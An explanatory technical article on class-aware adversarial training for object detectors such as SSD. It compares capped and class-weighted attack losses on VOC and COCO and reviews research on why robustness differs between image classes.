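# Class-aware adversarial training and uneven robustness across categories in object detectors

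## Object detectors, adversarial training and robustness per category

An object detector is a computer-vision system that finds the objects in an image, draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around each one and assigns it to a category such as person, car or bottle. Self-driving cars and surveillance cameras depend on detectors. As with other neural networks, an attacker who slightly changes the pixels can make a detector miss objects, mislabel them or report objects that are not there.

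The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacked images. It helps a great deal on average, but it helps some categories far more than others. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, trained a detector that kept a good part of its accuracy on cars under attack but almost none on cows. They reasoned that a category with many boxes in an image can dominate the attack, so their method gives each category in the image equal weight. Other researchers argue that some categories are inherently harder to defend, or that defences should focus on the visual features that all categories share.

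### How a single-shot detector learns

*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) describes a detector as a function that takes an image and returns K detections, where K varies from image to image. Each detection consists of a probability for each class, a probability for "background", and four numbers that give the position and size of a box.

Both of these papers test mainly on the single-shot detector, or SSD. Slower detectors first propose regions that might hold an object and then examine each one. Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015), in *SSD*, removed the proposal step by starting from a fixed set of default boxes, which cover the image in a grid at several scales and in several shapes, with four or six at each position. In a single pass, the network computes a score for each class and four corrections that shift and stretch the box towards the object, for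 every default box. Several default boxes usually respond to the same object, so non-maximum suppression then discards the overlapping duplicates.

During training, SSD uses overlap to decide which default boxes should learn from which object. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. SSD matches each true box to the default box that overlaps it most, then matches every other default box whose overlap with a true box exceeds 0.5. One object can therefore have many matched default boxes. In Liu and colleagues' example, a cat has two and a dog has one. Every unmatched default box counts as background.

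The loss, the number that training pushes down, combines two errors:

L = (1/N) × (L_conf + α × L_loc)

Here N is the number of matched default boxes and α is a weight, which Liu and colleagues set to 1. L_conf is the classification loss. For each box it is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, or to background if the box is a background box. L_loc is the box-regression loss, for matched boxes only. The network predicts four corrections to each box, two for the centre and two for the logarithms of width and height. The loss grows with the square of small errors in these corrections and in proportion to large ones. Background boxes vastly outnumber matched ones, so SSD keeps only the background boxes with the highest loss, at most three for each matched box.

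Dividing the loss by N stops crowded images from producing bigger losses than sparse ones, but it doesn't change each class's share of the loss within an image. If people account for 20 matched boxes and a bottle for 2, people supply ten elevenths of the matched-box terms, and the gradient will mostly reflect the people unless the bottle's losses are unusually large. Class-wise training changes how these terms are averaged. The logarithm is a separate source of imbalance. Because −log p has no upper limit, a single box with a tiny probability for the correct class can outweigh a dozen ordinary ones.

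### Attacks within a pixel budget

A gradient attack raises the loss that training lowers, by adjusting the image's pixels instead of the network's weights. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. Zhang and Wang chose ε = 8, about 3% of the scale, because they considered it large enough to test a defence while keeping the image similar to the original, though they conceded that the changes were noticeable. In their tests, a budget of only 2 cut an undefended detector's mean average precision, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms, from about 72 to about 4 out of 100.

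The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel value and changes every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the method's success to the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. An SSD input of 300 by 300 pixels in three colours has 270,000 values. Small changes that each raise the loss add up across these values to a large change in the output, while the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

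Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. After each move of size α (the step size), it trims the result so that no pixel leaves the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL))

where Π stands for the trimming. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual test of a defence. Working with small images of digits and everyday objects, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

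An attacker can target either of a detector's two losses. The attack A_cls raises only the classification loss, and A_reg raises only the box-regression loss. Chen and colleagues ran both against an ordinarily trained SSD that scored 75.2 on clean images. One FGSM step lowered the score to 16.2 with A_cls and 25.0 with A_reg, and ten PGD steps lowered it to 1.2 and 4.3 respectively. Zhang and Wang found that attacking the classification loss also made the boxes less accurate, and that attacking the box loss also made the labels less accurate. They attributed this to the large part of the network that both tasks share.

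An attack's step size (α) can decide whether a defence appears to work, so a robustness figure for a detector means little without the attack's budget (ε), step size and number of steps. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, noted that earlier detector studies had set α equal to the whole budget, so that each step could jump from one edge of the permitted range to the middle or beyond. Of the four step sizes they tried, a quarter of the budget was the most damaging. They also tested AARD, a defence that uses a second network to tell attacked images from clean ones. AARD's developers had reported a score of 41.5 under A_cls. Li and colleagues tested the released model with smaller steps, keeping ε at 8, and measured 0.7.

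### Adversarial training and its cheaper version

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ that most raises the loss on image x with its true labels y. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on those worst cases, averaged (E) over the training images. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximisation, and ordinary training on the attacked images performs the outer minimisation. Vanilla adversarial training of a detector uses the total SSD loss for L in both steps.

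Every PGD step needs its own backward pass through the network (the computation that yields gradients), so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Training on one-step FGSM images takes much less, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce their network's error rate against FGSM on handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But FGSM training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to withstand the one-step attack and loses its resistance to stronger attacks. *SORA* (2026) still treats this as the known limitation of FGSM training and includes the method as a baseline for that reason.

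"Free" adversarial training, from *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), reduces computation by using each backward pass to get the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, then updating both at once. It repeats this m times on the same small batch of images, so that the perturbation builds up over several steps as it would under PGD. According to *Fast is better than free* (2020), the perturbation carries over to the next batch, and training makes m times fewer passes through the data, which keeps the total computation at about that of standard training.

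In the 2019 experiments, raising the number of repeats from m = 2 to m = 8 increased an image classifier's accuracy under attack from about 34% to about 47% but lowered its clean accuracy from 91% to 86%. At m = 10, both figures were slightly lower than at m = 8. For detectors, Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both chose m = 4. Li and colleagues reported robustness comparable to that of full PGD training, which took many times longer. The method is also still used for classifiers, including all the adversarially trained models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

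MTD, which Zhang and Wang proposed in 2019, was the first serious attempt to fit adversarial training to detectors. They noticed that the gradients of the classification and box losses often point in different directions, so attacking the sum of the two can be a poor compromise. MTD therefore builds two attacked versions of each training image, one through each loss, and trains on whichever version gives the higher total loss. On the VOC benchmark, it scored 29.1 under an attack on the classification loss, against 18.3 for vanilla adversarial training, and 31.9 against 27.2 under an attack on the box loss. Its clean score was 48.0, far below the 72.1 of a standard detector. The extra attack also adds a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues counted 23 backward passes for each weight update when MTD uses ten-step attacks. MTD's advantage over vanilla training largely disappeared when Li and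 colleagues retrained both methods on SSD and attacked them with the smaller steps. MTD scored 19.6 under the classification attack, against 20.7 for vanilla training, and led by less than half a point under the box attack.

### The two benchmarks and their most common class

Nearly all the evidence on detectors comes from two labelled image datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes. Researchers usually train on the combined 2007 and 2012 sets (16,551 images) and test on the 2007 test set (4,952 images). The 2017 version of MS-COCO has 80 classes and 118,287 training images, and its 5,000 validation images serve as the test set.

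"Person" is by far the most common class in both VOC2007 and VOC2012. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) and *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012) list the number of objects in each class. Together, the two datasets have 40,058 training objects, of which 13,256 (33%) are people. Cars are next with 3,267, and sofas are the rarest with 814, or about one for every 16 people.

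The rarest classes in COCO make up a far smaller share of its objects than those in VOC do. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) counts 257,253 objects in COCO's person class and 198 in its rarest class, a ratio of about 1,300 to 1. The share of people is about the same as in VOC, though. According to the figures in *Microsoft COCO* (2014), nearly 270,000 of the 886,000 objects outlined in the first release were people, or about 30%.

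The datasets also differ in how many classes appear in each image. This matters for any method that balances classes within each image, because there is nothing to balance when an image contains only one class. According to *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Object Detection* (2019), COCO images contain 3.5 classes on average and VOC images 1.4. More than 60% of VOC images contain a single class, compared with 10% of COCO images.

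### Measuring robustness class by class

The usual score for one class is average precision (AP). The evaluator ranks all the detector's boxes for that class by confidence, then tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far) down the list. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, given here in points from 0 to 100. Under the VOC rules, a box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box by more than half, and a second box on the same object counts as an error. AP at this threshold is called AP50. COCO's main score averages AP over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and is lower, so the two should not be compared directly.

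Per-class robust AP is the same quantity measured on attacked images. Robust mAP is its plain average over the classes:

robust mAP = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_C) / C

where r_c is the robust AP of class c and C is the number of classes. The average gives every class the same weight, however many objects it has. "Person" therefore makes up one twentieth of the score on VOC and one eightieth on COCO, while supplying about a third of the objects in training. The loss and the score weigh the classes quite differently, and this is a large part of the case for changing the loss.

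An average across classes can hide a sharp drop in performance on one class. In a hypothetical example, two detectors each have four classes and have identical AP on clean images.

| Class | Clean AP, both | Robust AP, detector A | Retention, A | Robust AP, detector B | Retention, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80 | 34 | 43% | 52 | 65% |
| Car | 80 | 31 | 39% | 40 | 50% |
| Cat | 80 | 28 | 35% | 24 | 30% |
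| Bottle | 50 | 27 | 54% | 4 | 8% |
| Mean robust AP | | 30 | | 30 | |

Both detectors have a robust mAP of 30, but an attacker who wants to hide a bottle will nearly always succeed against detector B. The most direct measure of this weakness is worst-class robust AP, the lowest figure in the column, which is 27 for A and 4 for B. The range, highest minus lowest, is 7 for A and 48 for B. The standard deviation, which uses every class rather than only the two extremes, is 2.7 for A and 18 for B.

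Retention is a class's robust AP divided by its clean AP, so it measures how much of the clean AP remains under attack. Some classes are hard to detect even without an attack. The original SSD, trained on the combined VOC data, scored 86.1 on cats and 47.6 on bottles, so a low robust AP for bottles may only reflect that existing weakness. In the invented example, bottle is detector A's worst class by robust AP but its best by retention.

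Each of these measures can mislead when read alone. A detector that scores zero on every class has a range and standard deviation of zero, so evenness is valuable only if the detector also maintains its robust mAP. Retention can rise because clean AP fell, which is a real risk when adversarial training lowers a detector's score on clean images by 20 points or more. The worst-class score is also the measure most affected by chance. If COCO's rarest class is as common in the validation set as in training, its AP is based on about eight objects, and one more or one fewer detection would change it by several points.

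## Balancing the attack between the classes in an image

Adversarial training mainly makes a detector robust to the attacks it meets in training. If those attacks barely affect some objects, the detector learns from these objects much as it would from clean ones, and they stay vulnerable. Chen and colleagues argued that this happens when the training attack maximises SSD's total loss. In their example images, the detector still correctly detected some objects after such an attack. They attributed this to two imbalances in the loss. A single box's −log p can grow without limit, and some classes have more matched boxes than others.

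Objects compete in this way because they all share one perturbation. A gradient attack raises or lowers each pixel value according to the sign of the summed gradient. Suppose an image has 24 matched person boxes and 6 matched dog boxes, and raising a certain pixel value by one unit would add 1 to the loss of every person box and subtract 2 from the loss of every dog box. The sum is 24 − 12 = +12, so the attacker raises the value, which makes the people harder to detect and the dog easier. If the attacker averages the boxes within each class before adding, the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, and the attacker lowers the value instead. Under the plain sum, when such conflicts recur across the image's 270,000 values, the dog faces a much weaker attack than the perturbation budget would allow.

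Chen and colleagues took the idea from research on universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier when added to almost any image. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) built such patterns by taking gradient steps to increase the average loss over many images. With a budget of 8, their best patterns cut a classifier's accuracy on small photographs from 95.2% to about 13%. In theory, a pattern could make the average loss infinite by raising the loss on a single image, so they capped each image's loss. In Chen and colleagues' method, the objects in one image take the place of the images in the dataset.

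Work on classifiers also supports the concern about classes. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) found that a universal perturbation doesn't attack all classes equally, and traced the resulting uneven robustness to training with one perturbation shared by all classes. The parallel with detectors is loose, because a universal pattern has to work on thousands of images, whereas the objects in one image mostly occupy different regions, where the same perturbation can do different things. Conflicts arise where the pixels on or around one object also affect the network's output for another.

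### Capping the losses

The simplest of Chen and colleagues' methods, task-oriented adversarial training (TOAT), attacks both of the detector's losses at once but puts a ceiling β on each. The attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises

min(L_cls, β) + min(L_reg, β)

Chen and colleagues objected to MTD's separate attacks on the two losses because an image built using one loss may do little damage to the other task. Their ceilings are meant to let the attack target both tasks without either one dominating.

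The object-wise attack (OWA) applies the ceiling to each matched default box and adds up the results:

L_OWA = Σᵢ [ min(l_cls,ᵢ, β) + min(l_reg,ᵢ, β) ]

Here i runs over all the matched boxes in the image, so an object with five matched boxes contributes five terms to the sum. Object-wise adversarial training (OWAT) trains the detector on images attacked in this way.

Chen and colleagues set the cap β to 6 in their main experiments. A box's classification loss, −log p, reaches 6 when the network gives the correct class a probability p of about 0.0025. Below that probability, the capped term has zero gradient, so the box's classification loss no longer influences the perturbation. The perturbation can then act on boxes that the network still gets right.

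A single box with an enormous loss is less dangerous than the loss suggests, because its gradient stays bounded. The gradient of −log p with respect to the network's raw score for the correct class has size 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. The gradient is therefore only slightly larger for a box with p = 0.001 (0.999) than for one with p = 0.1 (0.9), but it falls to 0.05 for a box that the network still classifies correctly with p = 0.95. Without a cap, boxes on which the attack has already succeeded supply most of the gradient. This imbalance is a better argument for capping than the possibility of an infinite loss, though a cap of 6 removes a box only when the attack has almost completely succeeded on it.

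To choose the ceilings, Chen and colleagues trained TOAT on VOC with several values and tested each detector with ten-step PGD at ε = 8.

| Cap on classification loss | Cap on box loss | Clean AP | AP under A_cls | AP under A_reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 53.5 | 19.1 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 47.7 | 19.0 | 32.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 33.1 |
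| 2 | 6 | 52.9 | 22.6 | 30.2 |

Compared with no cap, capping both losses at 6 raised the score under A_cls by 4.5 points and lowered it on clean images by 3.9 points. The choice was not clear-cut, because capping the classification loss at 2 and the box loss at 6 scored slightly higher under A_cls and almost 10 points higher on clean images, but 3.2 points lower under A_reg.

The clean scores are also hard to explain by the cap alone. They fall steadily as the cap rises from 2 to 8, yet removing the cap brings the score back to 46.9. A very high cap should behave like no cap, so either clean AP recovers somewhere above 8 or the differences partly reflect chance in training. Chen and colleagues report one score per setting and compared the settings on the same VOC test images they used for their main results. The experiment also caps the loss of the whole image, as TOAT does, so it doesn't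 measure what the box-by-box cap contributes to the other methods.

### Giving each class the same weight

The class-wise attack (CWA) keeps the capped loss of each box but averages within each class before averaging across classes:

L_CWA = (1/C) × Σ_c (1/n_c) × Σⱼ [ min(l_cls,ⱼ, β) + min(l_reg,ⱼ, β) ]

C is the number of classes present in the image, n_c is the number of matched default boxes that belong to class c, and j runs over those boxes. Each box has a weight of 1/(C × n_c), so the weights within each class add up to 1/C. Class-wise adversarial training (CWAT) trains on images attacked using this loss.

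For example, suppose that each of the 24 boxes for the people has a loss of 1 and each of the 6 boxes for the dog has a loss of 2, all below the cap.

| | Person | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Matched boxes | 24 | 6 |
| Loss of each box | 1 | 2 |
| Summed loss | 24 | 12 |
| Share of the object-wise loss | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average loss | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the class-wise loss | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Weight of each box in the class-wise loss | 1/48 | 1/12 |

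The dog class's share of the loss rises from one third to two thirds, with each dog box weighted four times as heavily as a person box. Its share exceeds half because its boxes have higher losses. CWA equalises the class weights, but a class that is harder for the detector still contributes more to the loss.

The attacker follows gradients, which shift a little less. If the losses are all classification losses, a loss of 1 means the correct class has a probability of 0.37, and the gradient with respect to its score has a magnitude of 0.63. For a loss of 2, the probability is 0.14 and the magnitude is 0.86. The dog's share of the total gradient magnitude then rises from about 25% to about 58%.

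Because n_c counts matched boxes, it depends on the size of the objects as well as their number. Liu and colleagues gave the smallest default boxes in SSD a scale of one tenth of the image. In an input of 300 by 300 pixels, such a box covers 900 pixels, whatever its shape. An object that covers fewer than 450 pixels, or 0.5% of the image, can't overlap any default box by more than half, so it gets only the one match that SSD guarantees to every object. A larger object can match several boxes, but the number of matches doesn't keep growing in proportion to size, because SSD places its larger default boxes on coarser grids.

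In the object-wise loss, a nearby dog with nine matched boxes therefore counts nine times as much as a distant bottle with one. CWA removes this advantage when the two objects belong to different classes, so it also helps classes whose objects are usually tiny. But if a nearby car has nine matched boxes and a distant car has one, the nearby car still gets 90% of the car class's weight, and the attack may hardly affect the distant one. Chen and colleagues could have avoided this imbalance within a class by averaging within each object first.

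### Which loss updates the network

Chen and colleagues combined CWA with "free" adversarial training to save computation. For each minibatch (the small group of images in one training step), their Algorithm 1 goes through these steps four times:

1. Compute the gradient of the class-wise loss with respect to the perturbation δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the ordinary detection loss with respect to the network's weights, on the same attacked images, and update the weights.
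3. Add ε × sign(the gradient from step 1) to δ, then trim δ to the budget.

Step 3 moves every value in the perturbation by the whole budget, so a perturbation that starts at zero can only contain the values −8, 0 and +8. Step 1 averages the gradient over the minibatch. Taken literally, this produces one perturbation for the whole minibatch, as in Shafahi and colleagues' universal training, although Chen and colleagues describe a separate perturbation for each image.

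Step 2 is ambiguous in a more important way. In the printed algorithm, the class weights affect only the attack, and the network trains on the ordinary loss, which counts every matched box equally. But the text describes "adversarial training based on the proposed class weighted loss" as balancing the influence of each class during training, which suggests that the class weights also belong in the update. The formulas for TOAT and OWAT suggest this too, since they use a single loss for both the attacker and the network.

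A class-wise attack is a different method from a class-weighted update. With the losses in the example, the dog would account for a third of the matched-box loss in an ordinary update and two thirds in a class-weighted one. A class-wise attack still affects an ordinary update indirectly, because the boxes it hits harder have higher losses and so change the weights more. But if a class is weak because the network learns too little from its few boxes, changing the attack alone addresses only part of the problem.

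Two details favour the printed version. Chen and colleagues count two backward passes for each update, one for the attack and one for the weights, whereas the method in *Adversarial Training for Free!* needs only one because both gradients come from the same loss. The cap would also harm training. A box whose loss is above the cap has no gradient, so the network would learn nothing from the boxes it gets most wrong.

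No code from Chen and colleagues is available to settle the matter. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), who introduced AARD in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, describe CWAT as a way to generate better attacked images by attacking each category as evenly as possible. In the notes to their code, they write that neither MTD nor CWAT came with source code, and they provide reproductions of both. Their training commands for the two differ only in the type of attack. Li and colleagues, who also rebuilt CWAT, likewise describe it as a change to the attack. Later scores reported for CWAT therefore probably come from a class-wise attack combined with an ordinary training loss.

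### Where the class weights change nothing

On an image that contains only one class, CWA and OWA are the same attack. With C = 1 and n matched boxes, the class-wise loss is

L_CWA = (1/n) × L_OWA

and its gradient is the object-wise gradient divided by n. Since n is positive, every entry of the two gradients has the same sign. PGD uses only the sign, so both attacks take the same step. If they started from the same image, they arrive at the same image, and each later step matches as well. The same reasoning applies when an image contains several classes with equal numbers of matched boxes, because the class-wise loss is then the object-wise loss divided by C × n.

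The printed formulas contain only matched boxes, but Chen and colleagues add in an appendix that the attack loss also includes a certain percentage of the background boxes. They don't say how these boxes are weighted. If the class-wise version divides the matched boxes' losses by n but not the background losses, the background counts for relatively more, and the two attacks can differ even on a single-class image.

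Class weights also have no effect on many of the pixels in a mixed image. If raising a pixel value would increase the loss for both the people and the dog, the attacker raises it under any positive weights. If a pixel affects only the dog, its value moves by the full step in the direction that increases the dog's loss, however small the dog's weight. The sign operation discards the size of the gradient, so a small class is attacked less only at pixels where its gradient and the larger class's gradient have opposite signs. This weakens the general claim that the attack falls mainly on the dominant class. A dog among a crowd of people may avoid much of the attack, but a dog in an empty corner of the same image would receive almost all of it under either loss.

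These limits matter more on VOC than on COCO. Most VOC images contain a single class, so the two attacks are the same on them except for background boxes. The weights can change the attack far more often on COCO, where most images contain several classes.

The method also does not equalise the classes over a whole dataset. In a set of 100 training images, 70 might show only people, 20 people and a dog, and 10 only a dog. Whichever attack is used, the detector trains on attacked people in 90 images and attacked dogs in 30, and the class weights can change the attack only in the 20 images that show both. Adding the weights to the training loss would still give people a total weight of 70 + 20 × ½ = 80 and dogs 10 + 20 × ½ = 20, a ratio of four to one. A class that usually appears with many others would be at a further disadvantage, since it gets only a fifth of the weight in an image with five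 classes.

### Average results on VOC and COCO

Comparing CWAT with OWAT is the best test of the class weights, because both methods cap each box's loss and differ only in how they average the losses. Chen and colleagues trained both on SSD, along with TOAT and their own fast version of MTD. The scores below are for ε = 8, with ten-step PGD for A_cls and A_reg. On both datasets, a box counts as correct at an overlap threshold of one half.

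| Training | VOC clean | VOC A_cls | VOC A_reg | VOC CWA | COCO clean | COCO A_cls | COCO A_reg | COCO CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| MTD-fast | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| TOAT | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 9.8 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| OWAT | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 20.3 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
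| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 |

On VOC, the class weights brought no gain. OWAT was ahead of CWAT by about half a point in every column, which could be chance. On COCO, CWAT led OWAT by 4.2 points under A_cls, 1.5 under A_reg and 1.8 under CWA, and it also did better on clean images. Chen and colleagues attributed this contrast, which the single-class derivation predicts, to the number of classes per image. VOC images contain few objects and especially few different classes, so class weighting has little to balance.

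CWAT's 4.2-point lead over OWAT on COCO is still weaker evidence than it appears. OWAT beat MTD-fast under A_cls on VOC but fell 3 points behind it on COCO, so part of CWAT's lead comes from OWAT doing poorly there. CWAT led MTD-fast by only 1.2 points under A_cls and 2.1 under A_reg. COCO also differs from VOC in ways other than the mix of classes within an image. For example, it has four times as many categories. Chen and colleagues report no direct test of their explanation, such as training CWAT and OWAT only on images with several classes, or only on images with one.

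Results for the attack itself also give the view some support. On VOC, OWA left the OWAT detector with a mean AP of 22.9, and CWA left it with 20.3. For the CWAT detector, the figures were 22.4 and 19.9. Balancing the classes made the attack about 2.5 points stronger on average. Since the two attacks should coincide on single-class images, the difference must come from the minority of mixed images or from the background boxes. Robust mAP also favours CWA as an attack, since the metric and CWA both weight the classes equally.

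Whether CWAT outperforms MTD depends on which implementation of MTD it is compared with. Zhang and Wang reported 29.1 for MTD under A_cls on VOC, well above CWAT's 22.4. Chen and colleagues had no official code for MTD and did not know how many attack steps it used in training, so they chose the settings that came closest to the published results. Their fast version of MTD reached only 22.1. Dong and colleagues later listed the original 29.1 beside CWAT's 22.4, although the two numbers come from different test setups.

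The same table compares the methods under DAG, an older attack that pushes objects towards chosen wrong labels, and CWAT appears to win by 50.3 to 28.5. But CWAT's score came against a much weaker version of the attack. The DAG attack that Chen and colleagues ran left an undefended SSD with 29.1, whereas Zhang and Wang's version left it with 0.3. The A_cls scores also come from a mild test, and CWAT's advantage over vanilla training almost disappeared when Li and colleagues retested both with smaller attack steps.

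CWAT also scores much lower than the standard detector on clean images. It lost 23.9 points on VOC and 21.4 on COCO, where its score was barely half the standard detector's. Dong and colleagues attribute such drops to a conflict between learning from clean images and from attacked ones, which reweighting the classes in the attack does not remove. In an adversarially trained MTD detector, they found that further training on either kind of image raised the loss on most images of the other kind.

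Training takes comparatively little computation, at two backward passes per update. Chen and colleagues count 23 for MTD, but they assume ten-step attacks. The algorithm Zhang and Wang published takes only one attack step through each loss, which comes to 5 passes by the same method. Chen and colleagues measured fast CWAT as 3.19 times faster than MTD on four graphics cards.

They also tried CWAT on an SSD with ResNet-50 instead of VGG-16 as its backbone (the feature-extracting part of the network). The score under A_cls rose from 7.0 for standard training to 24.4, and the score under CWA rose from 1.6 to 25.0. Without an OWAT detector on the same backbone, these gains can't be credited to the class weights. Researchers still use CWA to test other defences, including in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026). Judging whether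 CWAT made the weak categories stronger requires the per-class figures, which Chen and colleagues printed for VOC, rather than the average score.

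## Why robustness differs between classes even when the data are balanced

Class-wise training assumes that a category is weak because others outweigh it. Researchers can check this with image classifiers. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, so no objects compete for the perturbation, and it can be trained on the same number of images from every class. If some classes are still far less robust than others, frequency can't be the whole explanation.

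### Cats and cars on CIFAR-10

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, studied CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten equally large classes. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another on PGD-attacked images with a budget of 8. For each class they then measured clean error, the share of unattacked images that the network misclassifies, and robust error, the same share for attacked images. These are the two hardest and the two easiest classes for the ordinary network, in percent:

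| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 | 27 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 | 46 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 | 63 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 | 70 |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image. Adversarial training cut robust error by 65.7 percentage points for cars but only 17.3 for cats, and it raised clean error by 4.3 points for cars and 23.5 for cats. (Xu and colleagues' text gives slightly lower figures for cats, 32.8% clean error and 82.4% robust error.) Retention, here the share of clean accuracy that survives the attack, was also far lower for cats than for cars, so the gap in robustness is not just a result of cats being harder to classify.

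### The same weak classes in many models

Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with a larger network, with a limit on the total size of the perturbation instead of on the change to each pixel, and with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to obtain guarantees of robustness. They also found gaps on photographed house numbers, but this is weaker evidence because the dataset contains far more 1s (the most robust digit) than 8s (the least robust).

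Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, fixed their experimental plan in advance and tested networks on six datasets, from handwritten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They recorded how far each class lay above or below a network's average accuracy, then compared these patterns between networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. Every pair of architectures on CIFAR-10 scored above 0.93, and changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay made almost no difference. Benz and colleagues concluded that the gap comes from the data rather than the network. However, most of these comparisons used ordinary training and clean images, so they mainly show that the same classes are hard for different networks when there is no attack. Similarities between five adversarially trained ImageNet models were also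 above 0.92.

The broadest comparison of robustness between classes is *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021), which tested four defences against five attacks on CIFAR-10. In all 20 combinations, cat was the least robust class and automobile the most robust.

Five years later, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, examined 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Cat was the worst class in 13 of them and dog in the other four, while automobile was the best in ten. They did not attack the models. Instead they gave each image a score

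g = √(π/2) × max(p_true − p_other, 0)

where p_true is the model's confidence in the correct class and p_other is its highest confidence in any other class. The score is a lower bound on how large a perturbation must be to change the prediction, and a class's score is the average over its images.

Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models have wider gaps between classes, but this finding depends on how the gap is measured. The difference between the best and worst class tends to grow with the average score, while the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, tends to fall. The scores also depend heavily on how confident a model is. Two models have almost the same accuracy under attack, 73.7% and 72.9%, but average scores of 0.105 and 0.488. The order of the classes within a model is therefore better evidence than any comparison between models. Most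 of the 17 models date from 2019 to 2021, so the study confirms the pattern mainly by applying a new measure, rather than by testing new defences.

### A boundary that moves towards the harder class

Cats were also the hardest class before adversarial training. Their clean error was about six times that of cars in both the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one. The wider gap may simply follow from lower overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues raised this possibility and examined it in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

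The model has two equally common classes, each a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points in d dimensions:

harder class: x ~ N(θ, K²σ²I)

easier class: x ~ N(−θ, σ²I)

Here θ = (η, …, η), so the two class centres lie at +η and −η in every coordinate. The harder class is K times as spread out as the easier one, with K > 1. The linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, adds a constant b, and predicts the harder class if the result is positive.

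1. Every coordinate carries the same information, so the best classifier weights them equally, with or without an attack. Only b, which fixes the position of the boundary, remains to be chosen.
2. Ordinary training picks the b that minimises the average clean error. More of the harder class ends up on the wrong side, because its points lie further from their centre.
3. An attacker with a budget ε smaller than η shifts every coordinate by ε towards the boundary. This has the same effect as moving the two centres to +(η − ε) and −(η − ε).
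4. Robust training therefore solves the ordinary problem again with the centres closer together.

The best constant is b = g(η) for ordinary training and b = g(η − ε) for robust training, where

g(η) = dη(K² + 1)/(K² − 1) − K√(4d²η²/(K² − 1)² + dσ²q), with q = 2 ln K/(K² − 1)

Xu and colleagues proved that g increases with η, so robust training lowers b. This moves the boundary towards the harder class, and the classifier therefore assigns more points to the easier one.

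A one-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Put the centres at +2 and −2, give the harder class a standard deviation of 2 and the easier class 1, and let the attacker move each point by up to 1. The errors, in percent, are:

| Training | Boundary | Clean error, harder class | Clean error, easier class | Robust error, harder class | Robust error, easier class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
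| Ordinary | −0.34 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| Robust | +0.24 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 35.2 | 10.8 |

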